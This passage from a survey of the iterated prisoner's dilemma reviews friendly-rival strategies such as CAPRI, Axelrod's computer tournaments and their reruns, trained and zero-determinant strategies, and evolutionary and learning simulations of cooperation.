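| 2 | Defects, copying round 1 | Defects, the opposite of player 1's last move | 1 and 1 |
| 3 | Defects, copying round 2 | Cooperates, the opposite of player 1's last move | 5 and 0 |
| 4 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 and 3 |

Both players earn 6 in the first three rounds instead of 9. An opponent can't exploit this way of correcting mistakes, because a player switches to anti-tit-for-tat only after their own mistake. Against ALLC, a player who defects by mistake keeps defecting, because anti-tit-for-tat plays the opposite of the opponent's last move and ALLC always cooperates.

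In *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, Murase and Baek extended the search to three rounds. To check whether a strategy is a rival, they treated the 64 histories as points on a graph and looked for any cycle in which the opponent defects alone more often than the player. With this method, they could use a supercomputer to rule out large groups of strategies at once instead of testing all 2⁶⁴ one by one.

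| Rounds remembered | Deterministic rules | Friendly rivals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0 | None |
| 2 | 65,536 | 8 | 1 in 8,192 |
| 3 | About 18 billion billion | About 7 trillion | About 1 in 2.6 million |

One of the three-round rules, CAPRI, is named after its five instructions:

- **Cooperate** after steady mutual cooperation.
- **Accept** punishment after defecting by mistake.
- **Punish** an opponent's defection once, then return to cooperation.
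- **Recover** if either player cooperates after mutual defection.
- **In** all other cases, defect.

After a mistake by player 2, player 1 defects once while player 2 cooperates, and then both return to cooperation. Each earns 5 over the two rounds instead of 6, so they recover faster and lose less than with TFT-ATFT.

This faster repair isn't safe with only two rounds of memory. Suppose player 2 defects, cooperates while player 1 punishes, and then defects again. Looking back two rounds, player 1 sees their own defection followed by player 2's. Player 1 would see the same thing after making a mistake and being punished, so player 1 accepts the second defection and keeps cooperating. Player 2 can cooperate once and then start again. The outcomes repeat CD, DC, CD, CC, with player 1's move first, which gives player 2 an average of 3.25 and player 1 an average of 2. With a third round of memory,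 player 1 can see that player 2 defected first, and so punishes the second defection.

Friendly rivals are consistent with the theorem about memory, because against any one memory-one opponent, some memory-one rule does at least as well as CAPRI. With the extra rounds, a single rule can protect a player against every opponent and also cooperate with a copy of itself. As with one round of memory, this works only without discounting.

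*Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* (2023) concludes that, for two players, there seems to be little reason to remember more than three rounds. It notes that friendly rivals become so rare among longer-memory rules that random mutation would hardly ever produce one.

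## Computer tournaments and computed best responses

In a round-robin tournament, every entry plays the repeated game against every other entry and usually against a copy of itself. The organiser ranks the entries by average payoff, so the winner depends on which strategies were entered. The winning strategy may be a poor response to some of its opponents, and two players who use it may not be in equilibrium.

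A very small tournament shows how much the results depend on which strategies enter. The table gives long-run average payoffs, including each strategy's match against a copy of itself.

| Field | ALLC | ALLD | TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 2 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| One of each and a second ALLC | 2.25 | 3 | 2.5 |
| One of each and a second TFT | 2.25 | 2 | 2.5 |

ALLD and TFT tie in the first field, and which of them wins depends on one extra entry. ALLD wins the second field even though it earns only 1 against TFT, where cooperating would earn 3.

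### Axelrod's two tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts in game theory to submit programs for the first computer tournament, which he reported in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). He received 14 entries, added a program that chose at random, and ran matches of exactly 200 rounds with the usual payoffs. TFT won with an average of 504 points per match, or 2.52 per round. The runner-up, by Tideman and Chieruzzi, averaged 500 points per match.

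The eight entries that Axelrod classed as never defecting first took the top eight places and scored close to 600 against each other. Their order depended largely on their scores against two lower-ranked programs, Downing and Graaskamp. TFT scored 597 against each of these two, while the other seven averaged 277 against Downing and 343 against Graaskamp.

In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) used the original scores to test other tournament formats. They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five in every possible way and had the group winners play a final. TFT won 11% of these tournaments, and Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30%.

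When only the top eight played each other, a program by Stein and Rapoport won and TFT tied for last. In their match, it scored 600 to TFT's 595, which is the result if it cooperates for 198 rounds and then defects twice. A known last round therefore gave an advantage to programs that kept track of the round number.

Axelrod's second tournament had 63 programs, and the players didn't know how long each match would last. TFT won again. Knight, Campbell and colleagues got the surviving Fortran code working and ran the tournament 25,000 times for *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025). TFT came first in 63% of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen came first in 31%.

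Borufsen's program mostly plays like TFT, but it tries to break out of mutual or alternating defection. Every 25 rounds it also checks whether the opponent seems to be defecting heavily or moving at random. It ranked tenth, ahead of TFT, when 1% of moves went wrong.

### Points and matches won

TFT can't outscore an opponent, so it won both tournaments without winning a match. In the first tournament, Rapoport and colleagues found almost no correlation between entries' ranks by points and by matches won (−0.10). In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs and occasional mistakes, the correlation was −0.45, so programs that won more matches tended to score fewer points.

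In *Extortion and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2012) reran a tournament of this kind with zero-determinant strategies among the entrants. ZD-GTFT-2 scored the most points. It is a generous strategy with χ = 2 and the probabilities (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4), and it never outscores its opponent in a long match.

Joss, an entry in Axelrod's first tournament, shows how such a strategy can still win on points. Joss copies the opponent's last move, except that it defects after one in ten of the opponent's cooperations. TFT and Joss soon reach mutual defection and stay there. In Axelrod's tournament, TFT scored 225 points and Joss 230 over 200 rounds. In a long match between ZD-GTFT-2 and Joss, ZD-GTFT-2 averages 2.35 points per round and Joss 2.67. ZD-GTFT-2 loses by more than TFT does but earns about twice as much per round.

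Knight and colleagues added the 2012 strategies to Axelrod's second tournament. ZD-GTFT-2 came first with 2.834 points per round, followed by Borufsen's program, GTFT and TFT. The other zero-determinant strategies were scattered through the ranking.

Extortionate strategies do well only when strategies are ranked by matches won rather than by points. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) reports a tournament of 176 strategies, repeated 50,000 times. ALLD won about 162 of its 175 matches and the extortioner ZD-Extort-4 won about 151, but neither was among the top 15 by points. The strategy with the most points won only 48 matches.

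### Trained strategies and their memory

Harper and colleagues took their entrants from the Axelrod library, an open-source collection of published and contributed strategies, and trained new strategies to score well against them. In their evolutionary method, a computer starts with 40 candidates and runs for 500 generations. In each generation, it keeps the ten best and replaces the rest with altered copies and combinations. A second method, particle swarm optimisation, moves a group of candidates towards the best results found so far.

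Trained strategies took the top 11 places. Three of them are tables of cooperation probabilities trained by particle swarm, which allows a fairly direct comparison of memory lengths.

| Trained strategy | What it remembers | Points per round |
|---|---|---|
| PSO Gambler Mem1 | The last round | 2.901 |
| PSO Gambler 1_1_1 | The last round and the opponent's first move | 2.912 |
| PSO Gambler 2_2_2 | The last two rounds and the opponent's first two moves | 2.938 |

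The extra memory added about 1% to the score. The overall winner scored 2.955, using the same information as the third strategy but never randomising. Training mattered more than memory here, since the best untrained strategy scored 2.857 even though it analyses the opponent's play in much more detail than the memory-one table does.

The trained memory-one strategy is roughly (1, 0.52, 0, 0.12). It opens with cooperation and passes the test for a partner, because 0.12 is less than 1 − 0.52. It differs most from TFT in its third number, 0, which means that it always defects again after defecting against a cooperating opponent. If an opponent defects once and then returns to cooperation, mutual cooperation resumes at once about half the time. Otherwise, the strategy retaliates and keeps defecting for as long as the opponent cooperates. When Harper and colleagues allowed only deterministic memory-one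 rules, training produced the grim trigger.

Memory seems to matter more when players make mistakes. When 5% of moves went wrong, no memory-one strategy finished in the top 15. The winner was Desired Belief Strategy (DBS), which is designed to distinguish accidental defections from intended ones. Two strategies trained with noise came second and third.

These strategies had an advantage because they were trained against many of the opponents they later faced. Harper and colleagues note that the best settings depend on the pool of opponents. In *Top Score in Axelrod Tournament* (2021), a new entry outscored all the earlier trained strategies.

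### Optimising a memory-one strategy

Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, calculated good strategies from a payoff formula. They assumed a player knows every opponent's four probabilities and must choose one memory-one strategy to use against all of them.

Against one opponent, the payoff is a ratio of two quadratic functions of the player's four probabilities. Neither function contains the square of a probability. If three of the probabilities are fixed and x is the fourth, the payoff therefore has the form

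(a + bx)/(c + dx).

This ratio either never falls or never rises as x goes from 0 to 1, so the player can always get the highest payoff by choosing 0 or 1, as Wang and Lin also found. Against several opponents, the player's payoff is an average of such ratios. If one rises while another falls, the average can be highest at a value of x between 0 and 1.

Each probability in the best strategy is therefore 0, 1, or a value at which a small change has no first-order effect on the average payoff. This gives 3⁴ = 81 patterns to check, of which 16 are deterministic. The others require solving polynomial equations, which quickly become too large. Glynatsi and Knight instead used Bayesian optimisation, a search method that estimates the payoff function from the points already tried and uses the estimate to choose the next point.

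They found the best memory-one strategy against each of 1,000 random pairs of opponents, then measured how close it was to extortion. The measure, from *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019), is the sum of squared errors (SSE) between the strategy's probabilities and the nearest vector that satisfies the extortion equations. An extortioner's SSE is zero.

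The median SSE was 0.17 and the mean was 0.34. 5% of the strategies had an SSE below 0.028, and 5% had one above 1.05. The best strategy was therefore rarely an exact extortioner, though it was often fairly close to one by this measure.

| Strategy | SSE |
|---|---|
| Factor-3 extortioner | 0 |
| TFT | 0 |
| ALLD | 0.06 |
| Grim trigger | 0.24 |
| WSLS | 1.24 |
| ALLC | 1.24 |

TFT has an SSE of zero because it is the fair case, with χ = 1. A low SSE therefore doesn't prove that a strategy is extortionate. Equally good strategies can also have different SSEs. ALLD and the grim trigger earn the same against any opponent whose four probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, so the SSE can depend on which one the search finds.

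Glynatsi and Knight then optimised a strategy with a longer memory, called Gambler, which uses both players' last moves and the opponent's first two moves. The search covers 17 probabilities instead of four, one for each of 16 situations and one for the opening move. They estimated Gambler's payoffs by simulating each 500-round match 200 times.

Across 152 random pairs of opponents, Gambler never earned less than the best memory-one strategy and often earned more. Theory predicts that it would never earn less, since Gambler can ignore the opening moves and play any memory-one strategy. The gains are more informative, because they show that one rule often can't play well against two opponents unless it can tell them apart.

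The earlier example with two noisy opponents, one unconditional and one responsive, shows how the opening moves help. The best deterministic memory-one rule averaged 3.33 against them.

A player could open with defection and look at the opponent's second move. If that move is cooperation, the player defects for the rest of the match, and otherwise cooperates throughout. This test identifies either opponent correctly 90% of the time. The player averages 4.41 against the unconditional opponent and 2.57 against the responsive one, or 3.49 overall, about 5% more than the memory-one rule earns. But the player must remember the opponent's second move for the whole match, and a player who remembers only the last two rounds would forget it.

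### Features that predict a high rank

Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, drew 11,400 random fields of 3 to 195 strategies from the Axelrod library to reduce the influence of any one field. They ran four tournaments with each field: a standard one, one with noise, one with a random ending, and one with both.

The table shows how some features correlated with a strategy's rank. First place has the lowest rank number, so a negative correlation means the feature goes with better results.

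| Feature | Standard tournaments | Noise of up to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation after CC | −0.50 | −0.21 |
| Cooperation after CD | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Cooperation after DD | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| SSE | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Share of the match remembered | −0.10 | −0.08 |

Memory length was only weakly related to success. This doesn't contradict the results of the trained strategies, because many poor strategies have long memories too. The measure is also crude. It counts a small finite-state machine as remembering the whole match, because the machine's state can depend on what happened at the start.

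In most types of tournament, the winner cooperated about as often as the average entry. TFT tends to do this because it copies its opponents. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why memory-one strategies have done so well, since a player can adjust its cooperation rate and its response to each outcome while remembering only the last round. More memory helps when opponents have patterns that a player can exploit.

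Extortionate strategies rarely ranked near the top, despite the correlation with SSE. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that these strategies try to exploit every opponent and can't return to mutual cooperation with strong ones. The trained strategies cooperate with strong opponents and exploit weaker ones.

No strategy did best in every type of tournament. DBS had a median rank of first in tournaments with up to 10% noise, but only the thirteenth-best median rank in standard ones.

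### How payoffs and entrants change the winner

One way to avoid choosing the entrants is to enter every rule of a certain kind. Rapoport and colleagues describe simulations by Kretz (2011) that did this for deterministic rules with memories of up to three rounds. Different prisoner's dilemma payoff tables produced different winners. The winner also depends on the payoffs when the entrants are ALLC, ALLD and TFT. If T is 4, TFT wins with 2.33 to ALLD's 2, but if T is 5.5, ALLD wins with 2.5.

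Even a tournament that enters every rule of a given kind tests them against one particular field, in which absurd rules count as much as sensible ones. There are also too many rules that use the full record of three rounds to enter them all, but only 2⁸ = 256 rules respond just to the opponent's last three moves.

Knight and colleagues added 209 library strategies to Axelrod's second tournament, one at a time. Original entries won all 209 of these tournaments. TFT won 177, Borufsen's program won 31, and another entry won one. When all 209 strategies entered together, making up most of the field, the trained lookup table EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 came first, though it had not won when added alone. Borufsen's program was the best of the originals, in 16th place.

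Recent tournaments have included language models. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes seven round robins among models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, most of which also included classic strategies. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), language models saw the record of earlier rounds and played with Axelrod's payoffs. They won more and scored higher relative to their opponents as matches got longer.

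Entrants can also coordinate. Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, describe how a team from Southampton University submitted 60 programs to the 2004 tournament. The programs could recognise each other from their moves, and most of them then sacrificed their own scores to raise a teammate's. The team took the top three places.

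## Simulations of evolving and learning players

In a tournament the set of strategies is fixed, so an entry can keep profiting from weak opponents. In simulated evolution, strategies that earn more become more common and weak ones disappear, so a successful strategy must also do well against copies of itself.

### How strategies spread

A typical simulation has N players, each with a strategy for the repeated game. The players meet, collect payoffs and then have a chance to change strategy. A player picks someone else at random and copies that person's strategy with probability

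1/(1 + exp[−β(π_other − π_own)]).

The number β is the strength of selection. When β is 0, payoffs don't matter and the player copies half the time. When β is large, the player almost always copies someone who earns more and almost never copies someone who earns less. Occasionally a player mutates, adopting a new random strategy instead.

Many studies assume that mutations are very rare, so that each mutant strategy either takes over the population or dies out before the next one appears. The chance that a single mutant takes over then has an exact formula, which Glynatsi and colleagues use in this form:

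1/(1 + Σ_{i=1}^{N−1} Π_{j=1}^{i} exp[−β(π_M,j − π_R,j)]),

where π_M,j and π_R,j are the payoffs of mutants and residents when there are j mutants. If the payoffs are always equal, the chance is 1/N. With N = 100 and β = 1, a constant advantage of 0.05 a round raises it from 1% to 4.9%, and a disadvantage of the same size lowers it to 0.03%.

Neutral mutants sometimes take over. Players who never defect first all earn the same against each other, however they would respond to a defection, so a cooperative population can lose its willingness to retaliate through chance alone.

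### From tit-for-tat to win-stay, lose-shift

The classic simulations are in Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund's *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations* (1992), which started with a random mixture of reactive strategies. Defectors spread first by exploiting the unconditional cooperators. Once the cooperators were gone, a small group of TFT-like players could grow by cooperating with each other. GTFT then replaced them because it recovers from mistakes.

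A year later they allowed all memory-one strategies, and WSLS did best in the long run. It corrects mistakes, as GTFT does, and also exploits ALLC players. A WSLS player who defects by accident against ALLC earns T and keeps defecting, so ALLC can't drift into the population and make it easier for defectors to invade.

Baek and colleagues later calculated these dynamics for the donation game, with 100 players, rare mutations and mistakes in 1% of moves. With only the four deterministic reactive strategies, the population mostly cycles from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back. A single TFT player among defectors has no other TFT player to cooperate with, so it earns nothing extra and takes over only 1.3% of the time. A single ALLC player has an advantage among TFT players, because two TFT players who make mistakes cooperate only half the time. A single ALLD player also has an advantage among ALLC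 players. The population therefore spends most of its time at ALLD, the hardest step to leave.

Allowing all 16 deterministic memory-one strategies changes the result when cooperating lowers a player's own payoff only slightly. The table shows the share of time the population spends at each strategy under fairly weak selection.

| Strategies allowed | Cost of cooperation | ALLD | WSLS |
|---|---|---|---|
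| Deterministic reactive | One example | 61.9% | Not available |
| Deterministic memory-one | Low | 10.9% | 26.0% |
| Deterministic memory-one | High | 26.6% | 7.8% |

With strong selection and a low cost c, WSLS reaches almost 100%. This changes near c = b/2, where ALLD starts to earn more against WSLS than players earn from mutual cooperation.

When the cost of cooperation is low, randomising helps reactive players, because it makes GTFT possible, but it reduces cooperation among memory-one players. Mutants close to WSLS do only slightly worse than WSLS, so they sometimes take over, and ALLD can invade some of them more easily. Many of the strategies that evolve are also imperfect versions of WSLS, such as (1, 0, 0, x), which take longer to recover from a mistake when x is small.

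### What happened to extortion

An extortioner never earns less than its opponent, so Press and Dyson's paper raised the question of whether extortioners would take over. Three studies published in 2013 found that in most populations they don't. The following averages for the factor-3 extortioner and the factor-3 generous strategy, found by solving their two payoff equations together with the usual payoffs, show why.

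| | Against an extortioner | Against a generous player |
|---|---|---|
| Extortioner earns | 1 | 2.5 |
| Generous player earns | 1.5 | 3 |

The extortioner beats the generous player by 2.5 to 1.5. But in a large population of generous players, a rare extortioner earns 2.5 while the generous players earn 3 from each other. When extortioners are common, they earn 1 from each other, and a rare generous player earns 1.5. Generous players therefore earn more than extortioners in any mixture of the two.

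Extortioners can spread among ALLC players, where they earn 3.73 and the residents earn 3. They do not take over, because they meet each other more often as they become more common, and the two strategies earn the same once extortioners make up four ninths of the population.

Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze found that zero-determinant strategies are generally unstable in evolving populations. *The Art of War* (Lee, Harper and Fryer, 2014) recounts their exception, a population in which players can identify an opponent's type. An extortioner can then overcome its main weakness by cooperating with other extortioners while extorting everyone else.

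Stewart and Plotkin found that generous zero-determinant strategies can replace extortionate ones, and that under weak selection no memory-one mutant is more likely than a neutral one to replace the best generous strategies. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found that in reasonably large populations extortioners, like tit-for-tat, can invade defectors and so help cooperation start, but don't persist.

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund also found two exceptions. The first is a very small population, where harming others improves a player's relative position. In a population of three, one extortioner earns 2.5 and the two generous players average (3 + 1.5)/2 = 2.25. In a population of four, everyone earns 2.5, and in larger populations the extortioner earns less than the others. The second exception is a contest between two separate populations, such as hosts and their microbes. Extortioners then never play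 each other, and the population that evolves more slowly benefits, much as an extortioner who has committed to a strategy benefits when the opponent adapts.

### Longer memories in small populations

Glynatsi and colleagues simulated strategies with memories of n = 1, 2 and 3 rounds in a donation game with c = b/2. Populations of 100 players start with ALLD and face at least ten million random mutants, one at a time. A longer memory raises the average rate of cooperation among strategies that react to the order of the opponent's last n moves, but makes almost no difference among strategies that only count the defections in those moves.

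In every setting, Glynatsi and colleagues saw high cooperation only when partner strategies were common. But random sampling is no more likely to find a partner when memory is longer. Of the strategies that always cooperate with a steady cooperator, half are partners when n = 1 and about 44% when n = 2, or 38% for counting strategies with n = 2. Counting strategies can sustain cooperation just as well once it exists, so the difference between the two kinds of strategy must come from how populations reach and leave cooperation.

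Sun and colleagues studied structured populations, in which people play only with their neighbours in a network. They assume rare mutations and very weak selection, and say that cooperation emerges when players cooperate more than half the time on average. The benefit-to-cost ratio this requires is

b/c = (Lτ + 1)/(τ + L).

The number τ describes the network and equals the ratio needed in a one-shot game. The number L depends on the strategies players can use, the length of the match and the rate of mistakes. In endless matches without mistakes, L is 5 for deterministic reactive strategies and 529/239, or about 2.21, for deterministic memory-one strategies. A population of N players who all meet equally often has τ = −(N − 1), which gives the thresholds in the second column.

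| Players can use | 100 players who all meet | Network with τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot moves only | Cooperation never emerges | 10 |
| Deterministic reactive strategies | 5.26 | 3.4 |
| Deterministic memory-one strategies | 2.25 | 1.89 |

L keeps falling as memory grows from one round to two and three, so cooperation becomes easier. Longer memory helps only in long matches. In short ones, players have little history to use, and shorter memories do better. Mistakes can also remove the advantage. If players make any mistakes, L becomes infinite for deterministic reactive strategies, and repetition no longer helps. Baek and colleagues likewise calculate that weak selection favours ALLD over the other three reactive strategies, whatever the cost of cooperation.

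Press and Dyson's theorem compares the payoffs available to one player against a given memory-one opponent, whereas L measures how much a whole set of strategies cooperates when its members compete with each other. Sun and colleagues' result therefore does not contradict the theorem, although they present it as a challenge to the view that a longer memory offers no advantage. Selection is also so weak that all strategies, even absurd ones, are almost equally common, so L is a poor guide to which strategies would survive strong competition.

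Li and Kendall (2013) use a proof to study memory and stability. They rate a strategy by the probability that it is a best response to an arbitrary opponent, and argue that for any strategy, some strategy with a longer memory has a higher rating. In one step of the proof, they take any strategy that remembers L rounds and construct an opponent that remembers one more. After a certain history, this opponent defects forever if the player makes its usual move and cooperates forever if the player makes the other move, so the original strategy can't be a best response to it.

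Their general comparison is less secure because it relies on a lemma that a best response to an opponent with L rounds of memory eventually repeats a cycle of at most L moves. Consider an opponent in the donation game who remembers the player's last three moves, and cooperates if they were CCC, CCD, CDD, DDC or DCC and defects otherwise. With b = 3 and c = 1, the best response is to repeat CCDD, which earns 2.5 a round but is one move longer than the lemma allows. The rating also depends on how likely each opponent is, and a strategy can spread without being an exact best response to any opponent.

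### Large populations and frequent mutation

Most of these studies use about 100 players and rare mutations. Nowak (August 2026) shows that both choices reduce cooperation. In his model, each player chooses one partner per generation for an infinitely repeated game, so the simulation doesn't have to run a game between every pair and can handle populations of up to 100,000.

The simulations cover more than the prisoner's dilemma. In each game, mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0. If only one player cooperates, the cooperator earns u and the defector earns 1 + v. Nowak simulated 289 such games, with u and v between −8 and 8. The table shows the results with 1,000 players and a mutation rate of 1%.

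| Game | Payoffs | Memory of one round | Memory of two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | u < 0, v > 0 | Maximum payoff | Maximum payoff |
| Stag hunt | u < 0, v < 0 | Maximum payoff | Maximum payoff |
| Harmony game | u > 0, v < 0 | Maximum payoff | Maximum payoff |
| Snowdrift | u > 0, v > 0 | Mostly below the maximum | Maximum payoff |

In a stag hunt, a player does best by matching the other player's move, and in a harmony game by cooperating whatever the other does. When u + v is greater than 1, two players earn more by taking turns defecting than by always cooperating, and the populations that reach the maximum payoff learn to take turns.

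To find out why payoffs stay low in small populations with rare mutation, Nowak measured how long populations remain cooperative or defective in a donation game with b = 1 and c = 0.95. This game is very demanding because mutual cooperation yields only 0.05 a round, while defecting against a cooperator yields 1, and a GTFT player can forgive at most 5% of defections.

Frequent mutation shortens the defective periods, which end only once there are enough TFT-like mutants to meet each other. With 1,000 players and very rare mutation, a defective period lasts about 80,000 generations, compared with a few hundred at a mutation rate of about 0.5%.

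Cooperative periods usually end when players drift towards being too forgiving and defectors invade. In a population of 100, mutation only shortens these periods. In a population of 1,000, a moderate mutation rate lengthens them, up to about 50,000 generations, or 2.5 times as long as with very rare mutation. Nowak attributes this to mutation keeping a mixture of strategies in a large population, which slows the drift towards ALLC.

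With somewhat stronger selection, the population of 1,000 is cooperative more than 90% of the time at mutation rates from 0.03% to 4%. Above about 5%, new mutants arrive faster than selection can remove them, and the population settles at an intermediate level of cooperation. Selection can also be too strong, because a population needs some randomness to leave mutual defection. The first few cooperators often earn no more than the defectors around them.

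Larger populations can sustain cooperation at higher costs. Nowak found high rates of cooperation among 1,000 or 10,000 players up to a cost of c = 0.997, but cooperation collapsed at 0.998. As c approaches the benefit b, the gain from mutual cooperation shrinks towards zero while the temptation to defect doesn't, so no population would be large enough to sustain cooperation at c = b.

These results show that one round of memory is enough for cooperation to evolve in the prisoner's dilemma, even with payoffs that earlier simulations suggested would prevent it. They also hold when matches end with a probability of 0.1% after each round, and when players update one at a time. But they depend on mistakes being rare. Players in the main runs make the unlikely move at least once in 10,000 rounds, and efficiency falls in some games when that minimum rate rises to about one in 100.

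### Why snowdrift games need two rounds

In a snowdrift game, a player does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. Suppose u = 2 and v = 7. Each player then gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 8 and the cooperator gets 2. The two players' combined score is highest when exactly one of them defects in each round, which gives an average of 5 per player.

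Two memory-one strategies achieve this. Players using Swap, (1/2, 0, 1, 1/2), exchange roles every round. Players using Hold, (1/2, 1, 0, 1/2), keep the same roles until a mistake occurs, and then the roles are reassigned at random. Each player averages 5 over a very long match.

Unlike Swap, Hold is not stable. A mutant using (0, 1, 0, 0) also keeps its role, but never volunteers to be the cooperator. Against a Hold player it almost always ends up as the defector and earns 8. Two mutants get stuck in mutual defection until one makes a mistake. They spend half their time there and average 2.5. A Hold player earns only 2 against a mutant, so the mutant displaces Hold completely and halves everyone's payoff.

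Swap can't spread in this population. A Swap player cooperates after half of the mutual defections, gets 2, and then expects the resident to take a turn, but the resident defects instead. The Swap player averages 0.67, less than the 2.5 that residents earn from each other. Nowak calls this situation the "Hold-trap".

Random populations tend to evolve toward the trap because Hold earns slightly more than Swap against random memory-one opponents, by about 0.04(u + v). If the simulation starts with Swap-like strategies instead, one round of memory is enough in every snowdrift game. It is also enough from a random start when mutual cooperation is the best outcome, and in most games on the line u = v + 1, where the cooperator and the defector earn the same. With two rounds of memory, there are many stable and efficient ways to hold or swap roles, and populations always evolved one of them.

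This is a limit on what evolution finds, since efficient memory-one equilibria exist in all of these games.

### Which mutants appear

Simulation results also depend on how new strategies are generated. Nowak sets each of a mutant's probabilities to its lowest value a third of the time, to its highest value a third of the time, and to a random value otherwise. When he drew every probability uniformly between the two extremes, few games reached the maximum. Successful strategies need some probabilities, such as pCC in the prisoner's dilemma, to be very close to 0 or 1, and uniform draws rarely produce such values.

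Baek and colleagues saw a similar effect in a population of 100 with rare mutations. Favouring extreme probabilities raised cooperation only slightly when players made mistakes in 1% of moves, but much more when they made mistakes in 0.01% of moves, especially at intermediate costs. The strategies that did well at the lower error rate are close to the grim trigger, with a small chance of cooperating again after mutual defection. They take a long time to recover from each mistake, so they do well only if mistakes are rare.

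Restricting players to deterministic rules has opposite effects at different memory lengths. In Nowak's simulations, the 65,536 deterministic two-round rules reach the maximum in every game, but the 16 one-round rules don't reach it in any prisoner's dilemma. Baek and colleagues found that one of those 16 rules, WSLS, can take over almost completely, but they used different payoffs. WSLS is a partner only if v is at most 1, and no prisoner's dilemma on Nowak's grid has v below 1.

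Cooperation tends to be harder to reach when mutants stay close to the existing strategy. Nowak cites two studies that found this. García and Traulsen used deterministic rules that mutate one response at a time, and Stewart and Plotkin made small changes to the four probabilities.

In Baek and colleagues' calculations, one strategy succeeds because the mutants that would beat it hardly ever arise. At intermediate costs, weak selection most favours (0, 1, 0, 0), the rule that also causes the Hold-trap. In the prisoner's dilemma, its player cooperates only after being the lone cooperator. Two copies cooperate in about a quarter of their moves, because an accidental cooperation starts a long run of one-sided help. ALLD earns b/3 against this strategy, more than the (b − c)/4 that each copy earns against the other. But almost every random mutant has some chance of cooperating after every outcome,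 and against such mutants (0, 1, 0, 0) behaves like ALLD. Random mutation almost never produces ALLD, because it is one of infinitely many strategies.

Cases like this support LaPorte and colleagues' advice to test several ways of generating mutants.

### A player who identifies its opponents

Lee and colleagues designed a player, IP0, that uses its whole history with each opponent. It can tell opponents apart but is not told which strategies they use.

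For the first ten rounds against a new opponent, IP0 chooses moves that lead to the outcomes it has seen least often, regardless of its score, so that it can estimate the opponent's four cooperation probabilities. Another IP0 player would follow the same rule, so its opening moves are predictable, and IP0 can also use these rounds to check whether the opponent is another IP0. With mistakes in 5% of moves, IP0 recognised 98% of players using a generous zero-determinant strategy after ten rounds, but misclassified 10% of IP0 players.

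IP0 then cooperates with its own kind. Against everyone else, it uses the memory-one strategy that gives its group the largest payoff advantage, given how common the group is. The table shows how often a single IP0 player took over a population, compared with a neutral mutant.

| Resident strategy | IP0's chance of taking over, relative to neutral |
|---|---|
| ALLC | 58.1 |
| Extortioner | 51.0 |
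| TFT | 43.6 |
| Generous zero-determinant | 16.3 |
| ALLD | 5.5 |
| WSLS | 2.0 |

None of these strategies took over a population of IP0 players in the same simulations, which used a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1.

IP0 can invade partners, even though no opponent can earn more than 2 a round against a partner in this game. Suppose the residents use GTFT and forgive two thirds of defections, the most a partner can. A player who always defects against them earns 2, the same as by cooperating, but reduces the GTFT player's payoff from 2 to −0.67. ALLD can't make use of this, because two ALLD players earn nothing from each other. IP0 players can, because once they recognise each other they earn 2 from everyone, while the residents earn less as IP0 spreads.

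The long memory therefore lets IP0 use different replies against different opponents, but against any one memory-one opponent it earns no more than the best memory-one reply would. Because evolution depends on relative payoffs, Lee and colleagues conclude that it isn't generally enough to consider only memory-one players in populations.

The test favours IP0 in some ways. The calculations assume that all the other players use a single strategy, so a mixed population would be harder to interpret. The ten rounds of testing are also a disadvantage if matches are short or the population is very small. An opponent that imitated IP0's opening could also receive IP0's cooperation without returning it.

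### Players who learn

In evolutionary models, strategies spread between players. A learner instead changes its own strategy during a long repeated game, and its opponent may be learning too.

In a model by Fujimoto and Kaneko (2021), *Exploitation by asymmetry of information reference in coevolutionary learning in prisoner's dilemma game*, two players continuously adjust their probabilities of cooperating. Each probability x changes at the rate

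x(1 − x) · ∂π/∂x,

where π is the player's own long-run payoff. The player raises a probability if that would increase the payoff against the opponent's current strategy, and lowers it otherwise. The factor x(1 − x) slows the change near 0 and 1.

One player learns a memory-one strategy with four probabilities, and the other learns a reactive strategy with only two, so the first player has strictly more options. The memory-one learner ends up with the higher payoff against a fixed opponent, as theory predicts.

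When the memory-one and reactive players learn against each other, the result usually reverses, and the reactive player earns more. Fujimoto and Kaneko attribute this to the memory-one learner's generosity. Because it takes its own last move into account, it sometimes learns to respond more leniently to defection, and the reactive learner adapts to benefit. They call this exploitation, but they compare the two players' payoffs, so it corresponds to outscoring.

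Extra options can't hurt a player whose opponent's strategy is fixed. Here, though, the opponent's strategy depends on what the player learns, and neither learner considers how its own changes will influence the other. An extortioner benefits when its opponent also ignores this influence and improves its own payoff in small steps.

Reinforcement learners estimate the value of each move from experience. A Q-learner with one round of memory stores eight numbers, one for each of the two moves after each of the four outcomes. After every round, it shifts the number for the move it just made towards the payoff received plus δ times the highest number stored for the new outcome. Against a fixed memory-one opponent, this amounts to solving the four-state decision problem by trial and error.

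Usui and Ueda (2021) solved the equations for two such learners who take turns optimising against each other. Of the 16 deterministic memory-one rules, only WSLS, the grim trigger and ALLD can be symmetric resting points. TFT cannot, for the same reason that it is rarely subgame perfect.

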